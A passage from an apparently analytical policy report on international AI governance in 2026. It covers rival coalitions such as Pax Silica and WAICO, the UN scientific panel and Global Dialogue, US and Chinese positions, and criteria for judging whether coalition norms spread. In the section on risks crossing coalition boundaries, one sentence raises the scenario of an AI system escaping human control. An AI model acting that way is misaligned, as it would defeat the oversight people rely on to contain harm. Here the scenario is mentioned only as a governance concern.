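Rival groups could lead countries to treat a shared safety problem as a question of loyalty. Several participants in the July discussion warned that Pax Silica and China's WAICO might together strengthen the impression that countries must choose between Washington and Beijing. A government could then reject a sensible safety test because the other side had designed it.

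Membership is not yet exclusive, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Costa Rica helped lead the UN negotiations that created the scientific panel, and joined Pax Silica in June 2026. India and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and, according to the Russian news site Nakanune (2026), voted nine days later for a Russian resolution on AI that China also supported. These governments don't seem to think they have to choose. That could change if either coalition penalised members for working with the other.

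Export controls might also reduce outsiders' willingness to cooperate. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that technology blockades weaken countries' ability and willingness to take part in global safety work. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the report, and many of the report's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes that the controls affect. The argument is still reasonable, because a government that cannot buy advanced chips may suspect that a proposed safety limit is another way to hold it back. A coalition could reduce that suspicion by publishing the evidence for each limit and applying the limit to its own developers first.

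The founders' rules may also become hard to change. Once companies have built their testing around one standard and regulators have written it into law, a newcomer that wants a different standard is asking them to redo that work. A fixed date for renegotiation, like Intelsat's, would give later members a chance to change the rules, and Ryan's proposal to involve exposed states from the start would avoid part of the problem.

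Giving every government an equal part in writing the first rules might make them fairer, but it might also make them cover frontier risks less. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the UN's first meeting on AI governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. A coalition could respond by offering technical help together with its safety rules, which would also make the rules easier for poorer states to follow.

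Coalition members may also race harder to stay ahead of outsiders. Amodei wants democracies to outcompete repressive governments, and a member that slowed down could seem to be helping those governments. His best answer is that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. In the two-state model that Roussel and colleagues studied, a leader that is far enough ahead pauses under some conditions, but the weaker state races. A lead therefore helps safety only if members use some of it to be careful, and it doesn't make the outsider more careful. Unlike his coalition plan, Amodei's later proposal for capability checkpoints would commit members to using the time this way.

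Finally, some risks cross the coalition's boundary whatever members do at home. Members can help outsiders protect themselves, for example by sharing software patches or ways to detect dangerous pathogens. This would reduce the damage from an attack, but it would do much less against an AI system that had escaped human control and that nobody could contain.

### What the UN can decide

The UN's work on AI includes all 193 member states, but none of its three main parts can require a developer to do anything.

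| Part of the UN track | What it produces | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions | Recommendations to all member states | They do not bind states or companies |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | An annual report and shorter briefs | It reviews existing research and cannot prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A meeting of up to two days each year and a summary by its co-chairs | It is a place for discussion and cannot adopt rules |

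The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the panel and the dialogue and limited both to non-military AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations with the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

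States first agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and it presented its report about 21 months later. The delay matters less for a scientific panel than it would for a regulator, but Ryan's verification process would have to move much faster to be ready before "the next major leap in capability".

The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part. The co-chairs found agreement on four broad points, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from ODET, the UN office for digital technologies. One was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Diplomats can build on such a statement, but it doesn't specify what developers should test.

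At the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs will have the slightly stronger task of trying to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. In its session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. No dialogue is scheduled after New York, so the only universal forum on AI could close without producing a rule.

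Agreement in the General Assembly has also become harder. In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's resolutions (Associated Press, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, 2024). In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the terms for the panel and dialogue without a vote. Six months later the United States forced a vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side.

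On 24 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved Russia's resolution supporting the panel and dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. A Russian diplomat cited by the Russian technology site CNews (2026) said Western countries objected especially to passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. Russia's sponsorship probably lost the text some votes too. The result shows that states can divide over a text about a body most of them support, but not that 57 governments now oppose the panel.

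Military AI is being negotiated separately, and progress is slow. In November the Russian site 72news (2026) reported that UN talks on regulating AI-based weapons had been postponed until 2028.

### American and Chinese positions

The US government objects to giving international bodies authority over AI. Before the February vote, an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said Washington would instead support work among "like-minded nations". In Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

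The groups Washington leads fit this position. Neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration puts any authority above its members, and the wider declaration on AI opportunity favours light regulation. The term "like-minded" fits less well, because Pax Silica's members don't share a political system.

Washington's partners also don't share its hostility to the UN. Australia, Israel and South Korea, which all signed in San Francisco, had joined an EU statement welcoming the scientific panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US government objects to UN authority but still takes part in some UN discussions. It sent a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue, where the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

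China presents itself as the defender of universal cooperation. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said, in VOA's paraphrase, that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". WAICO fits that position on paper because any state can join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended its launch, where he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

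WAICO's membership is still one-sided. Participants in the July discussion noted that it had no Western members and saw it as more about appearances than commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but that seems to have been wrong, since AsiaOne counted ten African states among the 29 founders.

China's support for universal institutions doesn't necessarily extend to a universal safety norm. At the UN in February, its representative urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many developing countries share this legitimate aim, but a worldwide programme of training and technology access could succeed without any rule on dangerous models. In the Security Council in September, however, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews, while the American representative rejected global governance.

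The United States and China are discussing incident warnings and tests in talks that no other country can join. The talks are an exception to both governments' positions, since the United States warns against giving authoritarian governments influence over AI rules and China objects to exclusive groups. Each government evidently accepts a closed arrangement with a rival when the risk of misunderstanding is high enough.

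### A network of groups or one institution

Kerry and colleagues argue against placing AI governance under one central body, at least for now, because AI changes quickly and no single organisation has all the expertise it would need. If several groups work on the same problem, one can fail without stopping the others, and governments can compare the results. Similarly, no central body governs the internet, and separate organisations maintain its technical standards.

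They admit that the internet is also a warning. Its connections helped harmful information spread, and engineers had to add security and privacy protections after the system was in use. Adding safeguards later is a poor plan for an AI risk that could cause irreversible harm the first time it occurs.

A network also loses much of its value if it splits. Kerry and colleagues cite Metcalfe's Law, under which a network's value grows roughly with the square of its membership. Forty states can form 780 pairs, but two separate groups of 20 can form only 190 each, less than half as many in total. The formula assigns every link the same value, so it understates the loss if the split separates the United States from China.

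Having more groups does not necessarily widen participation. Natorski describes a "paradox" in which many AI frameworks exist but only a few states take part continuously in the main ones. A small foreign ministry may not have enough staff to attend every group's meetings. A single institution would be easier for a small country to follow, and it could provide one place to report incidents and settle differences between definitions. But the United States would almost certainly refuse to give it authority over American developers, and a mistake in its rules would affect every member at once.

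Governments could combine the two approaches. One speaker in the July discussion compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing groups without creating new frameworks. The scientists in Venice proposed a stronger version, an international body that would bring together national safety authorities. It would first ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires", or warning levels that trigger action. It could later set standards for checking compliance, while national authorities would still supervise their own developers.

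This division of work seems more realistic than either extreme. Separate groups can experiment with tests, but they need a common definition of a serious incident so that one government's warning means the same thing to another. They may not need a powerful institution to write that definition. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues, although this is far easier for states in one country than for rival powers.

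### Signs that a coalition is a first step

A coalition's statement that it welcomes the world is weak evidence that its rules will spread. Five things that outsiders can observe would be more informative:

1. The coalition has an open accession rule, so an applicant knows what to do and no member can block it for an unrelated reason.
2. It publishes its standards in enough detail for others to apply them.
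3. Outsiders adopt those standards and change what they do, instead of only repeating the wording.
4. Rival groups have overlapping content, such as similar tests or the same definition of an incident.
5. Officials or technical staff in rival groups have regular channels for exchanging warnings and methods.

The evaluators' network and WAICO make a useful comparison because each is strong where the other is weak.

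| Test | Evaluators' network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Open accession rule | No, with the same ten members since 2024 and no published criteria | Yes, any state can join |
| Published standards | Yes, guidance on automated tests | None on frontier models so far |
| Adoption by outsiders | Possible, but no clear case yet | No standard to adopt yet |
| Overlap with a rival group | Some shared interest in evaluation, but no common test | A general aim of safe AI, but no common test |
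| Channel to a rival group | No formal one, though members take part in UN meetings | No formal one to the network, though Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica |

The network's July guidance could become part of a universal norm, but the network gives outsiders no clear way to join. Outsiders could still adopt its methods, as countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime have done with its export rules. If China used the guidance, or a jointly written successor, that would be stronger evidence that a universal norm is emerging than the admission of another American ally. One possible partner is a Chinese state research academy, which launched an initiative in Geneva in July to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks.

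WAICO's open membership will matter for safety only when members have a safety rule to follow. WAICO aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's account of its founding agreement, but a government can support that aim without testing a single model. A published testing standard would be a substantial step, particularly if China applied it to its own leading developers and countries outside WAICO could also use it.

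The fifth test may be the first on which either group's leading members make progress. If the United States and China start sharing methods for testing advanced systems, as they discussed before the Shenzhen summit, their evaluators could compare results on the same model. The two countries would not have to merge their coalitions or settle their argument about the UN to do this.
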